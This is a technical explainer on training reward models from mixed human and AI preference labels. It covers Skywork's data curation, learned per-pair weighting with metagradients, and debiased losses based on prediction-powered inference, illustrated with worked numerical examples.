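The developers started with SynPref-40M, their collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs. The developers kept 26 million pairs and trained seven reward models on them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For an eighth model, they added pairs from the discarded 14 million, with the labels reversed.

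### What counted as a human label

Before a person looked at a pair, language models identified its subject category, whether the preference was objective or a matter of taste, how controversial it was, and which qualities the user would want. They also wrote a guideline for judging that pair. People checked 500 of these descriptions. They accepted the subject category 96.2% of the time and the objectivity rating 87.4% of the time, and rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

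The annotator then read both answers and used the guideline to choose one. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine, and for code they used a language model to run the program. They could consult leading language models on anything but had to make the decision themselves. To save time, a language model had already marked the answers in many objective pairs as correct or incorrect. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes. Annotators worked first on objective, uncontroversial pairs and threw out those they couldn't decide.

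The developers call this human annotation because the person is responsible for the final choice. They later had several kinds of annotator relabel the same pairs, and measured agreement with the original human labels:

| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |
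| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

People without AI tools disagreed with the original labels on about one objective pair in five. The original annotators had AI help, so the comparison favors anyone with the same help. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that people without AI tools are worse judges of what people want. The 93% and 84% may be a little high, since the worked examples came from the same human-labeled set as the test pairs.

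### From a million pairs to 26 million

The first stage ran for eight rounds. It started from 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork dataset and grew to about a million. In each round, the developers did the following:

1. They trained a reward model on the AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-labeled ones.
2. For each human-labeled pair, they looked for unverified pairs with a similar conversation and description. If the reward model gave the person's choice a probability p of one half or less, they took eight. Otherwise they took 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one pair when p is 0.95.
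3. For each pair they had found, they retrieved similar human-labeled pairs and put up to eight of them in the judge's prompt. Several language models labeled the pair, each more than once, and the developers combined their answers.

The human labels show which kinds of pair the reward model does badly on, and in step 2 the AI judges do most of the extra labeling for those kinds. RLTHF instead had people label the doubtful pairs.

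People took no part in the second stage, which covered the other tens of millions of pairs. The developers kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the AI judges decided, again with human-labeled examples in the prompt. A second filter used a "gold" reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labeling.

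The developers tested this two-model filter by showing people random samples of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. With two older Skywork reward models in place of the new ones, the figures were 71% and 60%. The gold model, a reward model trained directly on the human labels, reached 84% and 88% alone, so it accounted for most of the filter's accuracy.

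### The human share

The developers say that fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of percent of the final training pool, went through full human verification. Out of 26 million pairs, 500,000 would be 1.9%.

Their account of the annotation work implies a much lower number. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, the team would have labeled between 78,000 and 117,000 pairs, or 0.3% to 0.45% of the 26 million. Reaching 500,000 would have taken nearly 13,000 a week. "Fewer than 500,000" is consistent with either figure, but about 100,000 seems more likely, and the developers' budgeting advice also suggests a human-labeled set of roughly that size. At the price per pair given earlier, 100,000 labels would cost between $10,000 and $70,000. They would make up about a tenth of the pairs in the first stage, which is the stage that used the human labels.

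### What the human labels added

The developers scored reward models by their average accuracy on public benchmarks. The table shows the results after eight rounds of the first stage, with an early version of the data.

| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No curation | 72.2 |
| Filtered by reward model and AI judges, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 74.5 |
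| Filtered with human labels and human-guided AI judges | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 83.0 |

In the second stage, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the starting set, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. The developers emphasize that the best human-guided result beat the automatic ones by 8 to 9 points. The gap is 4.8 points when only filtered sets are compared. The rest comes from reversing labels, which helped only when people had been involved in finding the ones to reverse.

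Most of this gap can't be attributed to the worked examples, because the human-guided training sets also contain the human-labeled pairs. A smaller experiment on the first round separates the two effects better. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people improved it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Putting similar human-labeled pairs in the judge's prompt added 0.9 points. Per pair, direct human work helped more than guidance, but guidance can be extended to another million pairs with almost no extra human work.

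In another experiment, the same annotators worked in three ways. Their labels raised a reward model's score from 71.0 by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also saw the AI-written descriptions, and by 3.2 when they followed the full protocol with its tools. They labeled a different subset of pairs each way, and reward models trained on the three subsets beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is within the noise. People contributed to this project largely by checking and directing AI tools.

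The AI judges have also improved. The developers combined all the language models they had used for annotation into one judge. It averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, apparently without human examples, while their best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8. The first-round experiment used older language models, so the finding that AI judges alone add almost nothing may not hold for newer ones. Benchmark pairs are also cleaner than public preference data, where many pairs have no clear winner.

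### One human label, many AI labels

If a developer pools 100,000 human labels with 26 million AI labels, the human labels make up about 0.4% of the total. In the earlier example of a judge that favors long answers, people had to supply about 39% of the labels on the affected pairs before the reward model ranked them correctly, so a 0.4% share would have been far too small.

Showing the judge human-labeled examples changes the AI labels themselves. Suppose the judge sees eight human-labeled pairs in which the shorter answer won, and they reduce its bonus for length from 1.3 to 0.3. If the shorter answer in a new pair has a quality advantage of 0.8, the probability that the judge chooses it rises from 38% to σ(0.8 − 0.3), or 62%. Every pair judged with such examples is then more likely to be labeled correctly than not, and the reward model learns the correct order with no extra weight on the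 human labels.

The first stage has about 900,000 AI-labeled pairs with up to eight human-labeled examples each, so each of the 100,000 human labels would be used up to 72 times on average. The second stage reuses the human labels whenever the best reward model's prediction differs from a label.

Reusing human labels also spreads their mistakes. Suppose an annotator picks the wrong answer and the reward model correctly gives that choice a probability of only 0.1. The retrieval rule treats this as an error by the reward model and fetches eight similar pairs, whereas it would fetch only one for a correct label that the reward model had given a probability of 0.9. The mislabeled pair is then likely to appear as a worked example when the AI judge labels those eight pairs.

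Random mistakes in the human labels should still do little damage, because the prompt includes other examples and the judge can also draw on its training. If 10% of human labels were wrong at random, fewer than one prompt in 2,000 would have errors in five or more of its eight examples. Mistakes that annotators share are much more serious. If they all prefer a confident tone in medical answers, all eight examples will reflect that preference, and so will the gold reward model meant to catch errors in the second stage.

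A correct human label can also be irrelevant to the pair it guides. The developers retrieve the closest examples, which may still be distant when a pair is on an unusual subject. They measure similarity from the conversation and its description, not the answers, so a pair in which one answer contains a factual error could guide the judge on a pair whose answers differ only in tone. Irrelevant examples are more likely for matters of taste, about a quarter of the data, because annotators gave those pairs lower priority. The developers also acknowledge that asking people to follow a written guideline may leave out minority preferences.

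### Training the judge on the labels instead

A developer can also train a judge on preference labels. Mahan, Phung and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). Their method, GenRM, shows the model a prompt and two answers and trains it to output the recorded choice. In a version that reasons in writing first, the model writes several arguments for each pair. DPO then makes the arguments that led to the recorded choice more likely and the others less likely.

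On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the untrained judge matched the recorded choice 67.75% of the time when it reasoned before choosing. The trained reasoning judge matched it 73.9% of the time, about as often as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. On RewardBench, the trained judge scored 81.9% and the untrained judge 77.8%. The trained judge transferred especially well from one set of reasoning problems to another. After training on UltraInteract, which covers math, code and logic, it scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs did worse than chance.

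UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge would learn human preferences, although Mahan and colleagues present the method as a way to match human judgment.

Training spreads each label's influence across all the judge's decisions, so random mistakes tend to average out. A worked example mainly affects similar pairs. A developer can inspect the examples, delete a bad one, and relabel the pairs it guided, whereas a trained judge would need retraining. Worked examples can also be used with models that a developer can only access through another company's service. With either method, a bias that the labelers share will affect the judge's decisions.

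### Tests by other researchers

On the developers' seven benchmarks, the Llama 3.1 8B version averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The developers also report that this version agreed with people on 81.2% of an internal test set, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. Other researchers have since tested the models, with less favorable results. Some later comparisons, such as the table in *Skill-RM* (2026), repeat Skywork's own figures rather than reporting new tests.

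*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. Language models wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then four prompts, each suited to one of the answers. Skywork's Qwen3-8B version chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs, the best result among the 24 model configurations, but picked the right answer out of four only 49.16% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The Llama version did slightly worse on both measures, although it had beaten the Qwen version by 6.5 points on the developers' benchmarks.

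The gain over Skywork's previous generation was also smaller on RMGAP. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base for both generations, the developers' average rose by nearly 16 points, while accuracy on RMGAP pairs rose by 3.3. Language models wrote the RMGAP prompts and answers, so it isn't a direct test of human preferences either, but the smaller gain suggests that the large gains depend partly on what the benchmarks measure.

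In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), language models trained against the two versions improved on test prompts by 0.393 with Qwen and 0.364 with Llama. These scores came from another reward model, ArmoRM, so they show only that the order of the two versions depends on the test. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) found that a Skywork reward model had the best average across three benchmarks, at 90.3%. However, it scored only 64.1% on following precise instructions, compared with 81.9% for a rubric-based judge.

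Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, three of them from Skywork-Reward-V2, for specific biases. They generated short wrong answers, short correct answers and long correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model favored long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average.

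A reward model can do badly outside its training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) concerns assistants that store facts about a user and can use them in later answers. Annotators compared answers written with and without those memories, and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 judged the same 291 pairs. It agreed with the annotators on 52.9% of pairs, less than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the answer without memories. It picked the answer that used the memories in 81.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 45.0%. When the researchers removed the memories from the model's input, it picked that answer in only 19.6% of pairs.

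## Learning how much weight each label deserves

Skywork's filters keep or discard each pair, and all the kept pairs count equally in training. A developer can instead give each pair a weight, a number that multiplies its loss.

### One weight per source

The simplest scheme gives every human label a weight of 1 and every AI label some other weight, c. Setting c to 1 pools the labels, and setting it to 0 discards the AI labels. RLTHF used a fixed weight of this kind by repeating each human-labeled pair four times. To choose c, a developer can train reward models with, say, five values and keep the one that best predicts held-out human labels.

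If the AI labeler's errors are random, c can be calculated from q, the fraction of pairs on which the labeler agrees with people. The labeler favors the better answer 2q − 1 times as strongly as people do, and the best weight for its labels is also about 2q − 1. An agreement rate of 68% gives 0.36.

When errors are systematic, using one weight per source is always a compromise. Suppose people label 45,000 pairs like the one in the earlier example, and the judge that favors long answers labels 110,000. People choose the short answer with probability 0.69 and the judge with probability 0.38. With equal weights, the reward model gives the short answer a probability of 0.47 and ranks the pair wrongly. Any weight c below 0.63 on the judge's labels corrects the ranking, but at 0.36 the probability is only 0.54. A smaller c brings it closer to 0.69, but also reduces the judge's influence on pairs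 whose answers are equally long, where its bias does no harm and its labels may be very good.

### Choosing weights by their effect on trusted pairs

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a separate weight for every pair. For this they need a target set, a small set of pairs whose labels they trust. They use it to choose the weights, not as ordinary training data. The problem has two levels:

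- **Inner level:** given the weights w₁, …, wₙ, train the reward model to minimize w₁ × loss₁ + … + wₙ × lossₙ.
- **Outer level:** choose the weights, none of them negative, so that the reward model produced by the inner level has the lowest possible average loss on the target set.

Trial and error is impractical for the outer level because a developer would have to retrain the model to see how changing one pair's weight affects the target loss, and the largest training set here has 155,577 human-labeled pairs. The metagradient covers every pair at once. It contains one number per pair, which is the rate at which the target loss would change if the developer raised that pair's weight slightly and retrained.

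*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced an efficient way to compute metagradients for large models by working backward through the steps of training. The paper also adjusted training to make it smoother, because if a tiny change in the weights can make training turn out quite differently, the metagradient is a poor guide to the effect of a larger change.

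In the length example, the reward model has learned the judge's bonus of 1.3 for the longer answer, while the target set reflects people's choices. Training pairs in which the short answer won push the bonus down, and those in which the long answer won push it up. A smaller bonus would reduce the target loss, so the metagradient favors more weight on wins for short answers and less on wins for long ones. Ideally, the process stops when a win for a long answer counts e^−1.3, or about 27%, as much as a win for a short one. The judge's odds of choosing the long answer are e^1.3 times too high whatever the difference in quality, so this weight cancels the bias on every pair. This correction doesn't require changing any labels or having people review the 110,000 AI-labeled pairs.

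Driss and colleagues don't work backward through a whole training run for each adjustment. They split the run into segments, usually 10 or 20, and proceed as follows:

1. Start with equal weights and train the reward model for one segment.
2. Measure its loss on the target set and compute the metagradient through that segment only.
3. Adjust the weights and train the next segment with the new ones.
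4. At the end of the run, return the reward model to its starting point, keep the weights, and begin again.

A run split into ten segments gives ten adjustments instead of one. But results were much worse when segments were so short that each metagradient covered only about one training step, which Driss and colleagues suggest may partly explain why some earlier researchers found little benefit from weighting. The method needs a modest amount of compute at this scale. With 77,000 human-labeled pairs and a reward model of half a billion parameters, it became competitive with less compute-intensive ways of selecting data after 58.3 GPU-hours.

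### A rule that can weight new pairs

Learning a separate weight for each pair provides no weights for new pairs. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that computes a weight from the text. An OpenAI embedding model turns the prompt and the two answers into lists of 1,536 numbers each. The rule multiplies each of these 4,608 numbers by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum x through log(1 + eˣ), which is never negative. The rule requires learning 4,609 numbers instead of one for each of about 45,000 pairs, and the two methods had similar test losses.

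The rule also saves computing. The researchers learned weights with the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which has 0.5 billion parameters. They then froze the weights and used them to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 45,000 human-labeled pairs from general conversations and 5,000 pairs on science, mathematics and coding. Both the separate weights and the rule improved on equal weights at every size. The rule also helped when they applied it to all 155,577 general pairs, most of which had not been used to learn it. A developer could learn the rule once, on a small model and part of the data, and weighting the remaining pairs would require computing only the embeddings.

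When human and AI labels are mixed, the rule doesn't account for who made each label. Its input is only the prompt and the answers, so it gives similar weights to human-labeled and AI-labeled pairs with similar text. A developer could fix this by adding the label's source as another input. The transfer tests used either human-labeled or AI-labeled pairs, not a mixture.

### 45,000 human labels and 110,000 from Gemini

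Driss and colleagues tested mixing on votes from Arena, the company behind the chatbot comparison site mentioned earlier. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel the 155,577 pairs, and its choice matched the visitor's vote on 68.1% of them. Their instructions listed "depth and detail" among the criteria, which may have led Gemini to favour longer answers.

They then mixed 45,000 pairs labeled by the visitors with 110,000 different pairs labeled by Gemini, so 29% of the labels were human. The target set, called Expert, contained 3,000 Arena votes on difficult, specialized prompts. Another 547 such votes served as the test set.

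With equal weights, the 45,000 human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, the 110,000 Gemini labels alone did poorly, and the mixture fell in between. With learned weights, the loss from Gemini's labels alone came much closer to that from the human labels, and the mixture gave the lowest loss of all.

The researchers also ran a version with 77,000 pairs from each source, which raised the human share to 50%. They wanted to separate the effect of noisier labels from the effect of having more of them. They plot this version's test losses but draw no separate conclusion from them.

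The main result supports weighting over pooling, but it doesn't show that a developer needs a separate weight for every pair, because Driss and colleagues compared learned weights with equal ones, not with the best fixed weight for Gemini's labels. If the visitors' votes were free of error and Gemini's disagreements were random, the pooled labels would carry about as much information as 46,500 human labels, barely more than the 45,000 alone. Giving every Gemini label a weight of 0.36 would raise this to about 59,000. Random errors alone could therefore produce both the disappointing pooled result and the gain from weighting, and a single weight might have captured much of that gain.

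But visitors make mistakes too, so some of the 32% disagreement must come from their errors. If two visitors agree with each other on only 75% of pairs, the same calculation makes the pooled set worth about 100,000 human labels. Pooling should then have helped a lot, and the fact that it didn't would suggest that Gemini's labels contain systematic errors, the kind that pair-by-pair weights can treat differently. The two explanations are hard to separate without measuring how often visitors agree with each other.

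The weighted runs also had an advantage over the unweighted ones, because they used 3,000 additional human labels in the target set. This doesn't affect the comparison between the weighted mixture and the weighted human labels, because both used the target set.

The weights can also overfit. With 155,577 weights and only 3,000 target pairs to guide them, the first few adjustments improved the test loss on Expert, but later ones fitted quirks of the target pairs. The researchers decided when to stop each run using only 100 other held-out pairs. The test set is also small, at 547 pairs, so accuracy measured on it would have a standard error of about two percentage points, and small differences in loss are uncertain.

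The weights did pick out bad labels in a simpler test. Driss and colleagues mixed human votes with 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the site. Training on this mixture with equal weights hurt the reward model, especially when there were few human votes. Weighting fixed this in almost all cases, and the weights of the flagged pairs fell as the process went on.

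### Training on trusted pairs or steering with them

A developer who has trusted pairs could train on them directly instead of using them to learn how much weight other labels deserve. To compare the two uses, Driss and colleagues switched to a target they call STEM, made up of science, mathematics and coding pairs. Paid annotators with relevant degrees or experience labeled some of these pairs, and checks of mathematical correctness provided the labels for others.

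One experiment used 33,000 general human-labeled pairs and between 1,699 and 6,796 STEM pairs. It compared three ways of using the STEM pairs: all for ordinary training, all for choosing weights, or 250 for choosing weights and the rest for training. The third gave the lowest loss on unseen STEM pairs for every number of STEM pairs tested.

This is probably the most useful finding for a developer with few trusted labels, because it shows that weights can be chosen without using up thousands of them. Even when only 250 trusted pairs were used to choose the weights, though, about 1,450 more were left to train on, so the result doesn't show that 250 are enough in total. Those 1,450 pairs may explain part of the gain, because the weights can increase their influence even though they make up only about 4% of the training set.

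The paper presents this experiment as a win over fine-tuning, but as described, the STEM pairs joined the general pairs in ordinary training, which is pooling. The two-stage recipe, which ends with fine-tuning on the trusted pairs, might be a stronger baseline.

Weighting had a large effect when the training data included no STEM pairs. A reward model trained on all 155,577 general pairs with equal weights had a loss of 0.6631 on STEM, only slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every answer a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.5572.

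Weighting the pairs worked better than dropping the less useful ones. In a separate comparison on the same data, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578. Three other methods estimated how much each pair contributes to the target loss and kept only the highest-scoring pairs, and the best of them, TRAK, reached 0.619. Another, TracIn, introduced a bias toward shorter answers. When it kept a tenth of the pairs, the shorter answer had won in 80.6% of them, compared with 40.3% of the full set, and the loss rose to 1.739. Selecting pairs with a target set can therefore distort the data in ways the developer didn't intend. Weighting changes the data less drastically and seems less prone to this.

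### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias that weighting removes

Driss and colleagues support their experiments with Informal Theorem 4.1, which is about a much simpler problem. A model predicts a number from two main features and a very large number of weak ones. The correct answer depends only on the first main feature, which we can think of as quality. A cheap labeler gets half the examples exactly right. On the other half, it adds δ to the correct answer when the second main feature, say length, is positive and subtracts δ when that feature is negative.

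Training on these labels gives the model the right coefficient for quality but also a false coefficient of about 0.4δ for length, no matter how many labels there are.

Fine-tuning on a few trusted examples only partly corrects the false length coefficient. The model has more features than there are trusted examples, so many adjustments would fit the trusted labels perfectly. Gradient descent finds the smallest one, which puts some of the correction on the weak features, where it doesn't help on new examples, and leaves part of the false coefficient in place. If v is the combined variance of the weak features and n′ is the number of trusted examples, roughly v/(v + n′) of the false coefficient remains, or about a fifth when v = 1 and n′ = 4.

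The theorem analyzes an idealized version of weighting that trains a model on every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half of the untrusted examples, and keeps the model that does best on the trusted examples. Some subsets contain only correct labels, and a model trained on one of these approaches the right answer as the amount of untrusted data grows. The trusted examples are needed only to distinguish good models from bad ones, and four are enough for that. On average, the chosen model's error is at most twelve times that of a model trained on correct labels, and both errors shrink to zero.

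This gives a clear reason to use trusted labels for choosing data, but it only partly applies to reward models. The bias that survives fine-tuning shrinks quickly as the trusted set grows. With v = 1 and 3,000 trusted examples, fine-tuning would remove all but about 0.03% of the false coefficient. The theorem matters in practice only if the weak features together are large compared with the trusted set, and it is unclear how to measure this for a neural network that starts from a pretrained language model.

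The proof also relies on half of the labels being exactly right. If a judge adds a length bonus to every pair, there is no such half to select. Weighting can still correct for that bonus in the Bradley-Terry example above by discounting wins for long answers, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Searching every subset of a real training set is infeasible, and Driss and colleagues say their theorems describe the best possible choice but do not show that metagradients find it.

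One companion theorem covers the case where wrong labels become so extreme that the best subset almost certainly contains none of them. In the other, every label is correct, but choosing examples still helps because the target differs from the training data. The same appendix shows that if the target and training data in this second example have the same distribution, no subset beats training on everything and then fine-tuning.

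### Rankings as well as test loss

Most of these results are test losses, which can mislead. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so scaling down all the scores of an overconfident reward model can lower its loss without changing how it ranks any pair. Best-of-N sampling would still pick the same answers.

One experiment avoids this problem. Driss and colleagues ranked language models by the average score the reward model gave their answers, then compared that ranking with the one from human votes. They measured the match with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and doesn't change if every score shrinks by the same factor.

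| How the researchers trained the reward model | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.541 |
| Weights chosen for Bradley-Terry loss on the target set | 0.565 |
| Weights chosen for ranking on the target set | 0.625 |
| Direct training on the ranking objective, no weights | 0.325 |

Label weights can be chosen for a different objective from the training loss. Ranking is a poor signal to train on, but it worked well for choosing weights. Over nine further tests, each with a different group of held-out language models, the median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for Bradley-Terry loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking. A weighting rule learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915. The correlations varied a lot between set-ups, but weighting for ranking helped in all of them.

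Arena has a commercial interest in ranking language models. It now offers AutoEval scores, which estimate where a language model would rank by using Arena's own reward model in place of human votes. Four of the seven researchers on the weighting paper list Arena as an affiliation, and the votes, the bot flags and the Expert set all came from Arena. The other three work at Hiddenweights, whose staff page lists one of them, Andrew Ilyas, as co-founder and chief scientist. The main vote sets are public, so others can check the results, but a test by people outside both companies would be stronger evidence.

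Driss and colleagues also did not train a language model against any of their weighted reward models. An average over ordinary test pairs may not reveal the flaws that reinforcement learning would exploit. Apart from those in the transfer tests, almost all the reward models had only half a billion parameters.

A trusted set can also be biased, and the weights will then reproduce its biases. The 3,000 Expert votes came from visitors to the same site that supplied the training data. If those visitors like confident answers too much, the metagradient will raise the weight of every Gemini label where the more confident answer won.

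### Other learned weights

In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a similar two-level method for reward models. They start from weights based on how uncertain the model is about each pair and how much its predictions disagree, then adjust them to improve performance on validation data. Their 12-billion-parameter reward model scored 90.5% on RewardBench after training on only 50,000 pairs, which they say matches models of similar size trained on far more.

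Li et al. (2026), in *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to training the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model. Their language models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, much larger than those in the Arena experiments, and gained up to 2.4 points on two benchmarks of open-ended answers. Features that depend on the stage of training accounted for over 70% of the weighting decisions, which suggests that a pair's best weight changes as the model learns. Fixed weights, including those that Driss and colleagues carry over to larger models, don't adjust to such changes.

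*DataRater* (2025) uses metagradients to learn a rule for valuing pretraining text. Filtering text with this rule reduced the computing needed by up to 46.6%. The rule also worked for models of other sizes, which is an early sign that such rules transfer.

Some newer methods need no trusted set. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps a weight of 1 for every pair whose label matches the model's preference and changes the weight only when the label conflicts with it. It reports that, in experiments with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the changes fell mostly on the flipped labels. *PORT* (2026) weights individual tokens, the words and word pieces that make up an answer, with a formula that reduces how much noisy labels distort each training step.

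These methods suit random errors, but like RLTHF's ranking by score gap, they can miss a bias that runs through all of an AI judge's labels, such as a preference for long answers. A trusted set labeled by people without that bias would reveal the error, even with only a few hundred pairs.

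## Correcting AI labels with a debiased loss

Weighting changes how much an AI label counts. A developer can also use a small human-labeled set to measure the AI labels' average error, then subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, one long and one short, and wants to know how often people prefer the long one. An AI judge labels every pair and picks the long answer 62% of the time. People label a random 1,000 of the pairs and pick the long answer 30.5% of the time, while the judge picks it 61% of the time on the same 1,000. The judge therefore overstates the preference by 30.5 points. The developer can subtract this from 62% to get a corrected estimate of 31.5%, without knowing why the judge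 is wrong.

### The loss and why it is unbiased

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the same subtraction to a preference loss. It uses three averages:

- H is the average loss on the human-labeled pairs, measured against the human labels.
- J is the average loss on all pairs, measured against the AI labels.
- K is the average loss on the human-labeled pairs, measured against the AI labels.

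The debiased loss is J + (H − K). For any given reward model, its expected value equals the loss that the developer would get by having people label everything. The proof takes three lines:

1. Rearranged, the loss is H + (J − K).
2. If the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of all pairs, J and K have the same expected value, so J − K is zero on average.
3. The expected value of H is the expected loss with human labels on every pair.

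Each individual loss is the standard −z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P), where z is the label and P is the model's probability that the first answer is better. The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but this must be a typo, because the derivative in its appendix matches the standard loss.

The second line of the proof fails if the developer has people label the pairs the AI probably got wrong. If the AI errs on 20% of all pairs but on 60% of those that people label, the correction will be about three times too large. Choosing pairs at random is the simpler way to avoid this, but a developer can also divide each human-labeled pair's correction by the probability of choosing that pair, provided every pair had some chance of being chosen. RLTHF's ranking gives most pairs no chance, so its human labels can't be used for the correction.

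The AI labeler also must not be trained on the human labels used to correct it. If it has memorized them, K equals H on those pairs, the correction is zero, and the errors on the other pairs remain. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point about prediction-powered inference, whose guarantees depend on predictions made independently of the data. When the only way to get a labeler is to train one on the small human set, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) trains several, each on all but one part of the set, and measures each labeler's errors on the part it didn't see. Its estimates were consistently more precise than those from setting aside some of the labels for training.

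### Targets of 10 and −9

The loss is linear in the label, so the three averages collapse into one ordinary loss with adjusted labels, which Pham and colleagues call targets. A pair without a human label keeps its AI label as its target. A pair with one gets

target = AI label + (all pairs / human-labeled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

With 1,000 human-labeled pairs and 9,000 AI-only pairs, the multiplier is 10. If people preferred the first answer and the AI scored it 0, the target is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. If people preferred the other answer and the AI scored the first 1, the target is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. If the two labels agree, the target is the shared label. A soft AI label of 0.6 with a human label of 1 gives a target of 4.6.

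In the length example, people choose the short answer with probability 0.69 and the judge chooses it with probability 0.38. The average target for the short answer is 0.38 on the AI-only pairs and 0.38 + 10 × 0.31 = 3.48 on the human-labeled ones. Over all 10,000 pairs, this averages to 0.69, which matches the human probability. Pooling the same labels gives 0.41, which is below 0.5 and so ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

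The correction makes training noisier. A training step moves the score gap in proportion to the target minus P, so when P is 0.5, a target of 10 moves it 19 times as much as a normal label does (9.5 versus 0.5). If the AI agrees with people on 68% of pairs, the whole correction comes from the 320 human-labeled pairs where they disagree, and a few careless annotations among them will matter a lot.

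The noise can outweigh the benefit. If the 10,000 pairs in the example are all alike, and the judge's choice on a pair is unrelated to the human choice, the corrected average has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 1,000 human labels alone. If only 1% of the pairs are of this kind, just ten human labels will cover them, and the standard error for those pairs rises to about 21 points. The reward model could then easily rank the responses in those pairs the wrong way round. The correction is still unbiased, but that helps little when a developer trains only one reward model.

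A target of 10 causes another problem because no probability can reach it. The loss for this target is −10 log P + 9 log(1 − P), which falls without limit as P approaches 1. A large neural network could keep lowering its loss by memorizing this one pair and widening the score gap forever, so the developer has to stop training early or restrain the model in some other way.

### How much an AI label is worth

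Driss and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with Arena visitors on 68.1% of pairs. The usefulness of these labels depends mostly on what the developer knows about their errors.

Suppose the AI's errors are random flips of the human choice. By the formula used earlier for rule labels, at 68% agreement one AI label is worth (2 × 0.68 − 1)², or about 0.13, of a human label on a pair where people are nearly evenly split. About eight AI labels can therefore replace one human label, and the developer can buy as many as needed. On a pair where 95% of people prefer the same answer, an AI label is worth only about 0.03 of a human label, because the flips hide how one-sided the preference is.

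If the developer assumes nothing about the errors, the AI labels are worth much less. The developer now has to learn what the errors look like, and only the human-labeled pairs can show that. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the best possible result for a correction of this type. They multiply the correction by a number λ, so that the estimate of an average becomes

human average + λ × (AI average on the other pairs − AI average on the human-labeled pairs)

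Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. Suppose the human and AI labels are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and agree with probability q. Their correlation is then ρ = 2q − 1. With an unlimited supply of AI labels, the best λ is ρ, and the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone. At 68% agreement, ρ² is 0.13, so the variance falls by 13%, the same reduction as from collecting 15% more human labels.

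With λ fixed at 1, the variance is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the rate at which the AI and human labels agree, compared with ¼ for human labels alone. This correction therefore helps only if q is above 75%.

| Agreement rate | Worth of one AI label if errors are random flips | Worth of 1,000 human labels, untuned correction | Worth of 1,000 human labels, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
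| 68% | 0.13 human labels | 780 | 1,150 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1,000 | 1,330 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1,250 | 1,560 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2,500 | 2,780 |

The last two columns assume unlimited AI labels. The first 9,000 provide most of the benefit. At 68% agreement, they make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,130. If the developer knew that the errors were random flips, the same 9,000 labels would be worth another 1,170 human labels on near-even pairs. Much of the apparent value of AI labels therefore comes from assuming that their errors are random.

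Disagreement among people also limits the gain. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, and every pair is equally contentious, then about 85% of people prefer the more popular answer. An AI that always picked that answer would agree with a single human label 85% of the time. Its correlation with the label would be about 0.71, so even this ideal labeler would at most double the effective size of the human sample.

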